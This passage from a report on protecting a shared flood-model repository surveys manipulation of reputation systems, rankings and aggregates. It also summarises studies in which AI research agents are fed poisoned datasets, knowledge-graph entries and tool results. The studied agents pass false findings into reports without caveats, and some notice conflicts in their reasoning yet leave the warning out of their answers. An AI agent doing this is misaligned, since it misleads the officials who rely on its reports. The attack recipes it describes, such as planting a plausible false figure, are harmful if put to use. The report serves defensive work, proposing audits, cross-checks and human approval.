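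The sources also have to be independent. Polymarket adopted Chainlink's combined price partly to answer complaints about token votes, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket just made Bitcoin bets settle instantly with Chainlink upgrade*. Pushing the price on one exchange could still change the combined price, because traders who exploit price gaps keep prices on the exchanges close together.

Suppose each of three flood reports has a 10% chance of being false. If they are independent, the chance that at least two are false is 2.8%. If all three copy the same agency's figure, the chance is 10%. Gauge readings, satellite images and insurance claims come from different organisations, so a repository could require two of them to agree before scoring models on a flood.

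### Limiting what one record is worth

A repository that rewards accurate models can spread the reward over many outcomes. If a prize of 20,000 depends on one flood, a contributor could profitably pay an official 5,000 to change the record. If it depends equally on 100 floods, changing one record is worth only about 200. Dai, Jia and Yu suggest similar limits for markets, including caps on how many shares a trader can hold and a random closing time.

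These limits don't affect a road contractor who stands to gain 200,000 outside the repository, or a stranger betting on the same record elsewhere. Operators should search for betting markets that use their sources and check the outcomes being bet on more carefully.

Random inspections help against both. Suppose officials recorded 200 floods as minor, including three that were actually serious. An inspector who visits 40 of the 200, chosen at random after the reports are in, has about a 49% chance of finding at least one of the three. Starting with the floods recorded just below the cutoff for a serious flood would probably improve the odds.

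### Waiting, correcting and settling disputes

The institute removed the false Russian advance before work began the next morning, so a one-day delay would have prevented the payout. It now notes on its map whether the day's changes are still in progress or final. A repository can likewise treat every outcome as provisional for, say, 30 days before scoring models on it. A delay matters little when a model predicts floods over decades, but a weekly hospital forecast may need a provisional score sooner.

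The repository should keep provisional figures as well as final ones. A reading deserves investigation if it jumps just before a deadline and falls back soon afterwards, or if no nearby instrument shows the same change. Honest errors and real events can produce the same patterns, so a suspicious reading is a reason to check the source, not to punish whoever benefited.

Some disputes will remain, and the minerals vote shows the danger of letting the largest holders settle them. A repository should write down what counts as a serious flood before anyone submits a forecast. It can then choose a small panel to settle disputes, the same way it chooses its model reviewers, and give each member one vote. The panel also needs to be able to declare an outcome unclear.

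Anyone should be able to challenge a record, but a challenge should suspend only that record, not the models scored on it. Otherwise, false complaints could disable a sound model. While a dispute is open, the repository can calculate the scores under each version of the outcome. If the 12% model scores better when the three disputed floods count as serious and the 11% model scores better when they count as minor, no town should switch models based on those scores.

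## Weighting contributors and combining their models

A repository with sound outcome records can score its contributors and give more weight to those with better scores. It must then combine several estimates of the same flood probability into the one figure that towns import. An attacker can interfere with either step, by faking a reputation or by adding models that pull the combined figure below the barrier's 11.1% break-even point.

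### How contributors earn reputations, and fake them

Reputation is most reliable when the repository bases it on accuracy, comparing past forecasts with what happened and giving more weight to contributors who did well. These scores are hard to fake if nobody has corrupted the outcome records, but someone who forecasts serious floods may wait decades for one to test their forecasts. An attacker can also forecast honestly for rivers they don't care about and then lie about the one they do, much as Jia Tan did two years of useful work on xz before adding the backdoor.

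Ratings from other users arrive sooner and work even for models that nobody can ever score. However, friends, or several accounts run by one person, can rate one another highly. An attacker can also damage a model from one account and repair it from another, so that the second account gets the credit.

A third method passes trust from one contributor to another. If the operators trust a hydrologist and the hydrologist vouches for an engineer, the engineer gains some of that trust. An attacker then only has to win over one trusted person.

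Contributors who get caught can abandon the account and open a new one, which researchers call whitewashing. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat it as one of three main threats to reputation systems, alongside careless or dishonest feedback and fake identities. Loiseau (2016) explains in *Network Economics* that an entry fee can prevent it. The fee has to exceed what one betrayal earns, which is 200,000 for the road contractor. The usual alternative is to give every newcomer little weight, but then honest newcomers lose influence too. Friedman and Resnick analysed this loss of influence in earlier work and, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), found that a system can avoid it if pseudonyms are free but nobody can replace theirs.

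Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with one another creates a different problem. Suppose that half of all models are good and that reviewers approve 85% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones. A reviewer who finds a fault should still expect a 54% chance that the next reviewer will approve the model. If the repository pays for agreement, the reviewer can expect to earn more by hiding the fault.

A method called peer prediction corrects this. It treats each verdict as a forecast of the next reviewer's verdict and scores it against what that reviewer decides. An approval counts as a forecast of a 71% chance of approval, and a rejection as a forecast of a 54% chance. Reviewers then score best on average by being honest, as long as the other reviewers are honest. But Loiseau points out that a situation where all reviewers approve everything is also stable, and one person with several accounts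 could easily set that up.

### Limiting damage to what a contributor has earned

In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami proposed a rule under which contributors can do no more harm than the good they have already done, plus a small allowance. They designed this "influence limiter" for websites that recommend books and films, but it also suits forecasts.

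Let q be the repository's current estimate, p the figure a contributor proposes and R the contributor's reputation. One way to apply the rule is to move the estimate only part of the way, to

q + β(p − q), where β is R or 1, whichever is smaller.

When the outcome o is known (1 for a flood, 0 for none), the contributor's reputation changes by

β × [(q − o)² − (p − o)²].

The term in brackets is the Brier score of the old estimate minus that of the proposal, so reputation rises when the proposal was closer to the truth. This term can't be lower than −1 and β can't exceed R, so reputation never falls below zero. Moving the estimate part of the way towards a bad figure also does at most that fraction of the harm of moving it all the way. A contributor's total harm across all forecasts therefore can't exceed the reputation they started with.

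The operators choose n, the number of fake accounts they want to withstand, and c, the total harm they will accept. They start each account with a reputation of c/n, so an attacker with n accounts can do at most c harm.

With c = 0.05 and n = 100, each account starts with a weight of 0.0005. If 100 new accounts propose a flood probability of zero one after another, the estimate falls from 12% to 11.4%, and the town still builds the barrier. With 154 accounts, the estimate would fall just below the threshold for building, which is about 11.1%, so the protection depends on the operators' guess about n.

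Honest newcomers also start at 0.0005. Suppose a hydrologist knows that certain rivers have a 30% chance of flooding, while the repository's estimate for all of them is 12%. The hydrologist's reputation would typically grow by about 2% with each outcome and take about 380 outcomes to reach full influence. Planning for 200 fake accounts instead of 100 would add only about 35 outcomes, because reputation compounds.

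Resnick and Sami proved the general version of this. The information lost from each honest contributor is at most proportional to log(n/c), and no method that gives the same protection can do fundamentally better. This is because an expert's early record looks much like a lucky guesser's. A system that could withstand unlimited fake accounts would therefore have to ignore every contributor.

The limiter has a serious weakness in a repository of decision models. It measures harm by forecast error, but an attacker can reverse the barrier decision while adding very little error. An account with a reputation of 0.08 could propose zero, pull the estimate down to 11.0%, and expect to lose only 1.4% of its reputation. The rule encourages honesty in contributors who want lasting influence, but the road contractor only needs to change one decision.

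Slow outcomes make this worse, because an account could use the same reputation to back changes on a hundred rivers before the first result came in. The operators can prevent this by setting aside the reputation behind each change until its outcome is known, so that it can't back other changes in the meantime. The limiter also counts only a proposal's immediate effect on the estimate, which leaves out the harm if later contributors trust a false figure and adjust their own.

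### Which trust networks resist fake accounts

Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function for computing reputation from links of trust is Sybil-proof, but that some asymmetric ones are. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on who holds which account. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, is symmetric.

Symmetric functions fail because an attacker can duplicate the entire network with fake accounts, links included. The duplicate of the most respected contributor has the same pattern of links as the original, so a symmetric function has to give both the same score. According to Loiseau, the impossibility holds even if the attacker can add only one account.

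Asymmetric functions start from accounts that the operators have chosen to trust. Max-flow, for example, treats each link as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and scores an account by how much could flow to it from the trusted accounts. If the only link from honest contributors to an attacker has a width of 1, the attacker's score is 1, however many fake accounts the attacker creates.

The attacker may still be able to overtake a rival. If part of the rival's trust flows through the attacker's account, the attacker can lower the rival's score by moving that outgoing link to a spare account that nobody trusts. Loiseau therefore classes max-flow as protecting scores but not rankings, and a related method, PathRank, as protecting both. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes max-flow as protecting both, but the spare-account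 attack supports Loiseau's classification.

Stannat and colleagues point out that a thousand fake accounts behind that single link can each score 1, for a total of 1,000 if the repository adds up their votes. The repository can prevent this by sending all the votes through the network at once, so that the fake accounts have to share the one unit.

Someone also has to choose the starting accounts, and the takeover of Croatian Wikipedia shows how much power that gives them. Many defences assume that honest accounts are well connected and that few links lead to fake ones, but *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work showing that attacks at the edge of the network defeat some of these defences. An honest volunteer who keeps a gauge on an obscure river may also have hardly any links, and would then look much like a fake account.

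### Popularity for sale

GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source software, lets users star projects, and developers often choose software by its number of stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) examined activity from July 2019 to December 2024 and found about six million suspected fake stars, and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them. In July 2024, the worst month, about one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had probably run such a campaign.

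Most of the projects seem to have been traps disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. GitHub or their owners had deleted 90% of them by the time of the check, compared with 5% of a random sample. Most were active for less than ten days, which may be long enough to infect some visitors.

Fake stars did little to bring projects lasting attention. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% rise in real stars the following month, about a fifth of the rise associated with a 1% increase in real stars. After two months the relationship turned negative. These are correlations, and owners who buy stars may also be worse at running projects.

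The detector looked for accounts that starred one project and then went quiet, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same projects within the same 30-day periods. It caught 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. A similar threshold would miss most attacks on a flood estimate, because such an attack may need only a handful of accounts. He and colleagues also warn that even if only 1% of the projects they identified were innocent, about 180 would be falsely accused. They advise against relying on star counts alone for important decisions and suggest that GitHub give more weight to stars from developers who use a project.

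A less obvious way to promote a model in a ranking based on head-to-head votes is to rig contests between its rivals. Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from two unnamed AI models, asks which is better and ranks the models by the results. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated an attacker who could tell which model wrote each answer. With 20,000 new votes, rigging only the contests that involved a chosen model raised it by four places on average. Rigging the other contests as well raised it by about ten, because results between rivals also affect the chosen model's rank. These gains were an upper bound under ideal conditions, but they suggest that someone could promote an 11% flood model by marking down its competitors, and that an operator who watched only the promoted model's ratings would miss much of the attack.

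### Agreement between people who usually disagree

The social network X designed its fact-checking system, Community Notes, so that a large one-sided group can't get a note published by numbers alone. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google now have similar systems.

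The core algorithm predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful, as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the average across all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, iₙ is how helpful the note is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's slant. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values, and normally publishes a note if iₙ is above 0.40.

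Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Ignoring the penalty, if both camps rate a note 1, its helpfulness is 0.8 and its slant is zero. If the first camp rates it 1 and the second rates it 0, its helpfulness is 0.3 and its slant is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. X would publish the note in the first case but not in the second. Both results are the same whether the first camp has ten members or ten thousand.

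An attacker can get around this by pretending to belong to both camps. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, simulated 100 fake accounts on real data from X. Each account rated 100 existing notes the way someone with an assigned viewpoint would, and the resulting viewpoints ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. When such accounts all praise the same note, the algorithm treats this as agreement among people who usually disagree. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a helpfulness score below the median, fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% over the threshold.

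A "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score when most of the raters lean one way. A bad rating from someone at the far end of that side makes the note appear to lean the other way, so the algorithm predicts higher ratings from people who haven't rated it.

Selvam and colleagues attacked only the core Community Notes algorithm, without X's other protections. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and their paper reports that X has since added defences against this attack. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, which helps attackers as well as researchers. Christiano (2016) observes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems are protected only by secret algorithms, by information that identifies malicious users, or by avoiding high-stakes uses. An open repository of decision models can't rely on secrecy, because towns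 need to know how it weights its contributors, and it can't avoid high-stakes uses such as flood barriers.

Suppressing a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters marked down every note they recognised as helpful, every note the system published was unhelpful. The algorithm filters out raters who keep disagreeing with the consensus. This filter removed most of the bad raters when they made up less than about 10% of all raters, but at 12% they had shifted the consensus enough to pass the filter. A repository that scores contributors against each other instead of against outcomes could fail in the same way.

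Even without any bad raters, the algorithm withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes in simulations that matched the real pattern of ratings. On X, 88% of the notes in early 2025 were still waiting for more ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X added a second scoring model in late 2025 to publish notes with fewer ratings. This reduces the delay but leaves fewer honest ratings to outweigh false ones.

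In a repository, this kind of rule works best for stated values. If road builders and flood campaigners both accept the weight a model gives to hospital patients, their agreement is good evidence that the weight is reasonable. Their agreement on a flood probability is much weaker evidence that the probability is accurate, because they may agree without having studied the river.

### Eleven models and one decision

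Suppose nine honest models estimate the town's flood probability at 8%, 9%, 10% and so on up to 16%. The mean and the median are both 12%, so the town should build. An attacker then adds two models that estimate it at 1%. The mean falls to 10% and the median to 11%, and at either figure the town should not build.

If all nine honest models had given a probability of 12%, the two false ones would still have pulled the mean down to 10%, but the median would have stayed at 12%. A median therefore protects a decision well only when most of the honest models are on the same side of the break-even point.

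Trimming doesn't help in the first case. If the repository discards the two highest and two lowest of the eleven models, the other seven average 11%. The attacker doesn't need extreme figures either. Two models at 10.9% would also lower the median to 11%, and they would look more ordinary than several of the honest ones. To reverse the result under the mean, both false figures would have to be about 7% or lower.

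A single false model affects the median less than the mean. One model at 1% would lower the mean to 10.9% and reverse the advice, but it would lower the median only to 11.5%.

Operators can measure how exposed a median is to false models by subtracting the number of models below the break-even point from the number above it. An attacker who adds more false models than this difference, or lead, is certain to reverse the advice. When the nine honest models range from 8% to 16%, five are above the break-even point and four are below, so the lead is one and two false models are enough. When all nine are at 12%, the lead is nine, and ten false models are certain to succeed. The repository can publish the lead next to the estimate, so a town knows when two new accounts could change its decision.

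Weighting models by their contributors' reputation can protect the median even when the lead is small. Suppose each of the nine established models has a weight of 1 and each new account's model has a weight of 0.1. The two false models then have a combined weight of 0.2, too little to overcome a lead of one, so the weighted median stays at 12%. To change it, the attacker would need eleven new accounts, or two accounts that had each earned a weight above 0.5.

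### Why the COVID-19 hub chose a median

Each team in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub sent a range of figures for each week, from very low to very high, and the hub combined the teams' figures at each point in the range. It first used the mean, but switched to the median in July 2020 because occasionally a team's forecast was badly out of line with the data already reported and pulled the mean with it.

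Evan Ray and other researchers at the hub later compared the median with trained ensembles, which give more weight to teams with better recent scores. They concluded that an equally weighted median was a good choice for public health officials because the teams' relative performance was unstable. A team that scored very well in one phase of the pandemic could do poorly in the next, when its weight was highest. Trained weights could help where some teams had a steady record of good forecasts.

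The hub's evidence concerns honest mistakes, which may fall on either side of the truth and partly cancel out. An attacker's models all push the same way, so the hub's experience probably overstates how well a median would hold up under attack. Trained weights also let an attacker gain influence by forecasting accurately. If the weights depend only on the last twelve weeks, a team could forecast well for twelve weeks, submit one false forecast when a decision was due, and have a clean record again twelve weeks later. Basing the weights on a longer period would prevent that, but they would adapt more slowly when conditions change.

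A flood repository can't train weights this way because each river might have only one or two serious floods in a generation. It could instead give equal weights to established contributors and small ones to newcomers, and use scores on outcomes known sooner, such as monthly river levels, to decide when a newcomer becomes established.

### When many models are really one

Combining models works best when their errors are independent. If the errors of N equally good models have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

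N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty models are worth 1.9 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of such models would ever be worth more than two.

Copying creates this problem even when nobody enters a false number. If two towns copy the 10% model from the original nine, adjust the local prices and publish the results, there are eleven models, three of them at 10%. The median falls to 11%, which reverses the advice. The mean is 11.6%, so it is the safer choice here.

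AI tools make this more likely. Generating twenty models of the same river at 35 cents each would cost 7 dollars. The models could differ in layout, wording and even method but all use the flood probability from the only report online, which the road contractor may have commissioned. Twenty honest users could each submit one, so checks for fake accounts would not detect the problem.

The repository should therefore group related models, reduce each group to one estimate, and take the median of the groups. Treating the three 10% models as one brings the median back to 12%. If lineage records don't show which models are related, operators can run all the models on the same hundred rainfall scenarios and look for pairs that give nearly identical answers in every scenario. Models submitted in good faith may also match closely because they use the best available data, so grouping them shouldn't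 count against their authors.

An attacker can respond by adding random variation to each copy so that their answers match less closely. The attacker might also make a false model resemble an honest one so that the two share a group, then pull the group's estimate down. Using the oldest reviewed model to represent each group would prevent this, but would delay honest improvements until a reviewer approved them. If every model of a river depends on the same gauge, the repository should show the town a single estimate and name the gauge.

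## Deciding when an AI agent or institution may rely on a shared model

Weighting contributors protects a town only if the town uses the combined estimate. An AI agent working for the council may instead pick one entry from the repository and act on it. In 2026 experiments, agents that chose their own data this way often passed on false results and rarely noticed anything wrong. Auditing the data before use prevented most of the harm, and so did having a second source the attacker hadn't reached.

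### How a false figure produces a convincing answer

Suppose the council asks its agent whether to build the flood barrier. The agent turns the question into search terms, reads the titles and descriptions of the results, and chooses an entry. It then calls a tool, such as a database query program, which returns a flood probability. The agent treats that figure as an established fact.

Now suppose an attacker has uploaded a newer entry that gives 11% and attributes the hydrologist's 12% to a faulty gauge. The agent uses 11%, just below the barrier's break-even point, and advises against building. It cites its source, shows the calculation and explains why it preferred the newer figure. A councillor who checks the reasoning will find no mistake in it, because the only error is in the data.

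The attacker doesn't need to know what the council will ask. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) showed that a short text added to one frequently retrieved page could get agents to promote an attacker's chosen product or business when answering many different questions. Filters that look for hidden commands would miss a false flood probability, which contains no command. The detector in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reliably caught obvious poisoning but missed almost all small edits within existing text.

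### 450 runs with a poisoned dataset

In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) measured how often research agents accept altered data. They took real data on five topics: hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility in Europe, traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of AI use on people's motivation. For each topic, they altered a copy of the data, gave it a misleading description, and put it on a data-sharing platform such as GitHub or Kaggle. The copies stayed private but appeared public to the agents. One researcher altered the data, and another wrote the research questions, which never mentioned a dataset.

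The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each worked five times on three versions of every question, with the data altered in either of two opposite directions, for a total of 450 runs.

The agents downloaded the altered data in 84% of runs. The attack fully succeeded in 49.56% of runs, meaning that the false findings appeared in the final report without any caveat. In another 9.78%, the findings appeared with caveats or some suspicion. Agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and usually blamed poor methods instead of tampering. Full success was most common with Gemini, at 62%, followed by Claude at 55% and Codex at 31%. The attack worked about equally well in both directions, so an attacker could choose which conclusion the report reached.

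Prompts that asked for a more critical analysis cut the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61% to 27%, but didn't clearly make agents better at recognising altered data. Agents flagged it in 3% of runs with the simplest prompt and 6% with the most critical one. With more critical prompts, they instead downloaded the data less often or set it aside as unsuitable for the question. A town can't count on that, because a false estimate for its own river would be relevant to its question.

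Some agents accepted an altered copy of a sound dataset and repeated the criticisms of the original's methods that they had read in the copy's description. One agent wrongly described an altered dataset as pre-registered, meaning that its makers had published their research plan in advance. Another credited an altered copy with a citation that belonged to the original. Finding both versions therefore does not protect an agent that believes the altered copy's description of the original.

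All five topics are open to dispute, and agents may be harder to mislead about well-known facts. The flood risk of a small river is more like the disputed topics, because an agent is unlikely to know anything about it beforehand.

### Five checks before using the data

Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two defences in another 450 runs, 150 for each column below. For the first, they told the agent to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. For the second, they added an audit of the data's provenance.

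| Share of runs | Simple prompt | Scientist persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the altered data | 86% | 81% | 40% |
| Agent flagged it | 8% | 31% | 77% |
| False results reached the report, with or without caveats | 77% | 55% | 9% |

With the persona alone, the attack still fully succeeded in 16.67% of runs. Adding the audit cut that to zero in 150 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. The audit flagged the data in only 77.33% of runs. In the other 34, the attack did not fully succeed for other reasons, such as the agent never using the data or adding caveats about it.

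The audit has five checks. The odds ratio for each check measures how much a bad result raised the odds that the agent would rate the dataset as high risk.

| Check | What the agent looks for | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Related datasets | Disagreement with other data on the same subject | 648 |
| Statistical anomalies | Impossible values, or values spread too evenly | 145 |
| Referencing papers | Credible publications that use the dataset | 33 |
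| Social markers | Stars, downloads and citations | 30 |
| Caution about poisoning | Signs that someone altered the data to bias results | Not reported |

Comparison with related datasets was the strongest predictor of the agents' verdicts, followed by statistical anomalies. The explicit warning about poisoning was a weaker predictor, but it may have made agents more alert during the other checks. These ratios don't directly measure how often each check was right.

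Several of the checks would be weaker for the flood estimate. A small river may have no related dataset to compare with. Social markers such as download counts are easy to fake, and three of the four platforms in the experiment counted uploaders' downloads of their own datasets. The altered datasets contained strong false trends, whereas a flood probability of 11% is possible and in line with neighbouring rivers. The audit is therefore more likely to catch a large distortion than a change of one percentage point.

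Using several agents helped because they tended to miss different cases. Counting a dataset as flagged if any of the three agents flagged it raised detection from 77% to 96% with the audit, and from 31% to 72% with the persona alone.

Running the audit as a separate task may also help. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that supported false conclusions. AI models consistently recognised these documents as misleading when asked to check them, but research agents could still adopt the false conclusions during a long investigation. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

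### False entries in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores things as nodes and the relationships between them as links. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) used a knowledge graph of software code that has 42 million nodes and is in real use. They planted 19 false nodes across five scenarios, recorded what an agent concluded, and then removed the nodes. In a sixth scenario, they changed the properties of an existing node.

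One scenario concerned SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database through a form or web address. The researchers added a reference to a nonexistent function that supposedly cleaned users' input before it reached the database. Before the change, the agent correctly reported that it couldn't confirm any protection. Afterwards, it followed the false links and concluded that the risk appeared to be mitigated.

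The researchers tested nine models, with 30 trials each, using a tool that returned the same false entries: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When asked directly whether the code was protected, the models accepted the false claim in all 269 valid trials, including six in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 added caveats. A repeat with a live database gave consistent results.

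Acceptance depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general security analysis, it fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the responses hedged instead of giving a verdict, so the lower rates don't show that the models had spotted the false entries. A hedged response also wouldn't be enough for a council deciding on a barrier, because it eventually needs a yes or no answer.

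GPT-5.1 rejected the false claim every time the researchers pasted it into a message, but accepted it every time a tool returned it. A town should therefore test its agent with the tools the agent will use in practice.

The researchers also compared several defences.

| Defence | Result | What it means for a repository |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | An attacker can't change the graph through the agents' connection | Suits agents that only consume models, but contributors still need to write |
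| A second tool that searches the source code | Acceptance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25% in three models | Works if the attacker hasn't also corrupted the second source |
| Asking whether an attacker planted a particular entry | Models reconsidered in 97% to 100% of trials with a real tool | Somebody must already suspect the right entry |
| Asking for general scepticism | Models doubted sound data exactly as often as false data | Doesn't separate good models from bad ones |
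| Telling the agent beforehand to verify everything | No measurable effect | A standing instruction is not enough |
| Showing the agent an earlier version | Exposed new entries, but models still accepted changed properties in 97% to 100% of trials | Would probably miss an edit from 12% to 11% |

Read-only access is the simplest of these, and it works with any model. Cross-checking is more useful to a town that can't control who contributes. But the test of cross-checking had only ten trials per model, and the second source plainly showed that the function didn't exist. A vaguer source may not be enough. In another test, an agent found no mention of the function in the organisation's work records and explained this away by saying that the records didn't cover every change.

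When an agent rechecks an answer, it also has to use different evidence, because thinking again doesn't help if it goes back to the same corrupted entry. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents a false first result on 24 tasks and then let them try again, with two trials per task. When the second attempt returned clean data, agents that started afresh were right in all 48 trials, and agents that reviewed their first answer were right in 47. When it returned false data again, both groups were wrong every time.

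### Claims that agents can't test

Agents resist false data better when they can test it. The models that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested mostly refused to recommend insecure code, regardless of what the graph contained about it, because they could recognise the danger in the code itself. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro when they were given false security advice. The agents rejected claims that the code in front of them contradicted, and most readily accepted claims they couldn't test, such as how an outside program behaves when it runs.

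A flood probability is hard to test in the same way. The agent can check the multiplication, but it can't observe enough floods to tell 11% from 12%. An attacker who understands this will change the probability rather than the multiplication.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models have replaced all those in the three attack studies. The closest to a retest is *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, September 2026), which altered the results that agents got from tools. In the main test, 14 models repeated a plausible false search result 68% of the time on average. In a smaller follow-up test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the false result about half the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, these four switched to the false answer in 33% to 40% of cases.

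These results give no reason to assume that upgrading the model will solve the problem. However, even newer models have appeared since, and the factual questions tested are simpler than decision models.

In the main test, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that passed on a false search result or calculation. Yet in their reasoning, two Qwen models noted a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they passed on a false calculation, and they often worked out the right value. An operator who keeps this reasoning may therefore find warnings that the answers left out.

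Marking search results as having low reliability only cut the average acceptance of false answers from 75% to 70% across six models. An "unreviewed" label in a repository may therefore do little to protect agents. Download software that refuses unreviewed models unless a person allows them would be safer.

### A procedure for relying on a shared model

These results suggest the following procedure for a town and its agent.

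1. Write down the decision, the options and what the town would do without the model. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given persistently misleading results could do worse than agents given none, so the town needs to be able to decline a model.

2. Confirm the publisher, signature and version, and give the agent read-only access. Tell the agent exactly what each check covers. In one task in *AgentAbstain* (2026), eleven models failed to question an impossible set of health and location records. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, relied on the approval of a tool that didn't check for that problem.

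3. Run the five-part audit as a separate task before the main agent sees the entry, preferably with agents from different developers. Have them examine the data before they read its description, which the attacker may have written. Persuasive wording shouldn't raise the score of an unknown source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) recommends scoring provenance and content separately and using the lower of the two.

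4. Cross-check the figure against a source that an attacker would have to corrupt separately. For the barrier, this could be the river agency's own flood records. Two entries that rely on the same gauge count as one source. If there is no independent source, treat the figure as untested even if it passes the audit.

5. Calculate the break-even point of each important input and compare it with the range of values that the sources give.

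6. Run the model again without each source in turn, and then without all the suspect ones together. Suppose the agent averages four estimates of 13%, 12%, 12% and 7%, and the last is new. The average is 11%, so the model advises against building. Without the new estimate the average is 12.3%, and the model advises building. Removing any of the others doesn't change the advice. The decision therefore depends on the new estimate, which may be false or may reflect a real change, such as a new embankment upstream.

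7. Require human approval if the margin is thin or the action is irreversible. A margin is thin if removing one source reverses the advice, or if an input could cross its break-even point without leaving the range found in step 5. Building a barrier is irreversible in practice, whereas renting temporary barriers for one winter isn't. If the margin is wide and the town can easily undo the action, the agent can go ahead.

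8. Save the model's version, its sources and the results of these checks, so that the town can find the decision again if someone later discovers a problem.

### The cost of checking

Checking a single decision like the one about the barrier takes little computer time. In Tao and Yin's experiments, one attempt took an average of 17 seconds, and two attempts with detailed checking instructions took 40 seconds. But an agent that checked 10,000 small decisions a day this way would need about 64 more hours of running time each day. The instructions may not be worth including, because when only the first result was false, two ordinary attempts took 36 seconds and succeeded on every task, while two attempts with the instructions succeeded on 97%.

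The audit will also reject some good models. In Gyevnár and colleagues' experiment, it flagged a sound dataset in three of 150 runs (2%). Suppose that 100 of 10,000 datasets are poisoned and the same rates apply. The audit would flag about 77 poisoned datasets and 198 sound ones, so 72% of its warnings would be false alarms. If three agents made independent errors at that rate, and any one of them could flag a dataset, they would catch about 96 of the poisoned datasets but also flag nearly 600 sound ones. An agent or institution should therefore examine a flagged dataset more closely before deciding whether to reject it.

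A town could avoid much of this work by refusing all submissions from unknown contributors. When Zhang and colleagues removed user-written content from the agents' search results, they blocked the attack but made the reports worse. In a flood repository, refusing unknown contributors could exclude the volunteer who has the only gauge on the river.

Towns can save money by sharing the audit. A perfect check on the flood estimate was worth at most 3,200 to one town but up to 1.6 million to 500 towns together. The repository could pay for the audit and the search for independent sources, leaving each town to test the estimate against its own prices and margin. A corrupted audit would then mislead every town at once, so two organisations should audit the estimate separately and publish their evidence.

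### Whether human reviewers do better

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues didn't test people, so human analysts might have accepted the same false entries. Other research is mixed. For *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) wrote 82 research tasks that they considered straightforward for people but hard for agents. The best of 16 agent set-ups, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 68.3% of them. Because the tasks targeted agents' weaknesses, they don't compare agents with people neutrally.

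People have trouble with long analyses too. In an experiment described in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), scientists reviewed research done by AI agents. Those who could question a separate audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the work by hand. The researchers built the audit agent they tested, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a human approver should have such help.

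Reviewers also disagree. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged whether each of 40 analyses by AI agents had major errors. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40. One person's approval is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound, and a model used for an expensive, irreversible decision should have two independent reviewers.

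A person can, however, look for evidence that the agent cannot access. An official can telephone the hydrologist, visit the gauge or ask residents how high the water came. The official should see the margin, the audit results and the sources that could reverse the advice before reading the agent's polished report, which would look just as convincing if the data were false. In the example with four estimates, the official should first call whoever published the 7% and ask what they measured and when.

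## Finding corruption late and undoing it

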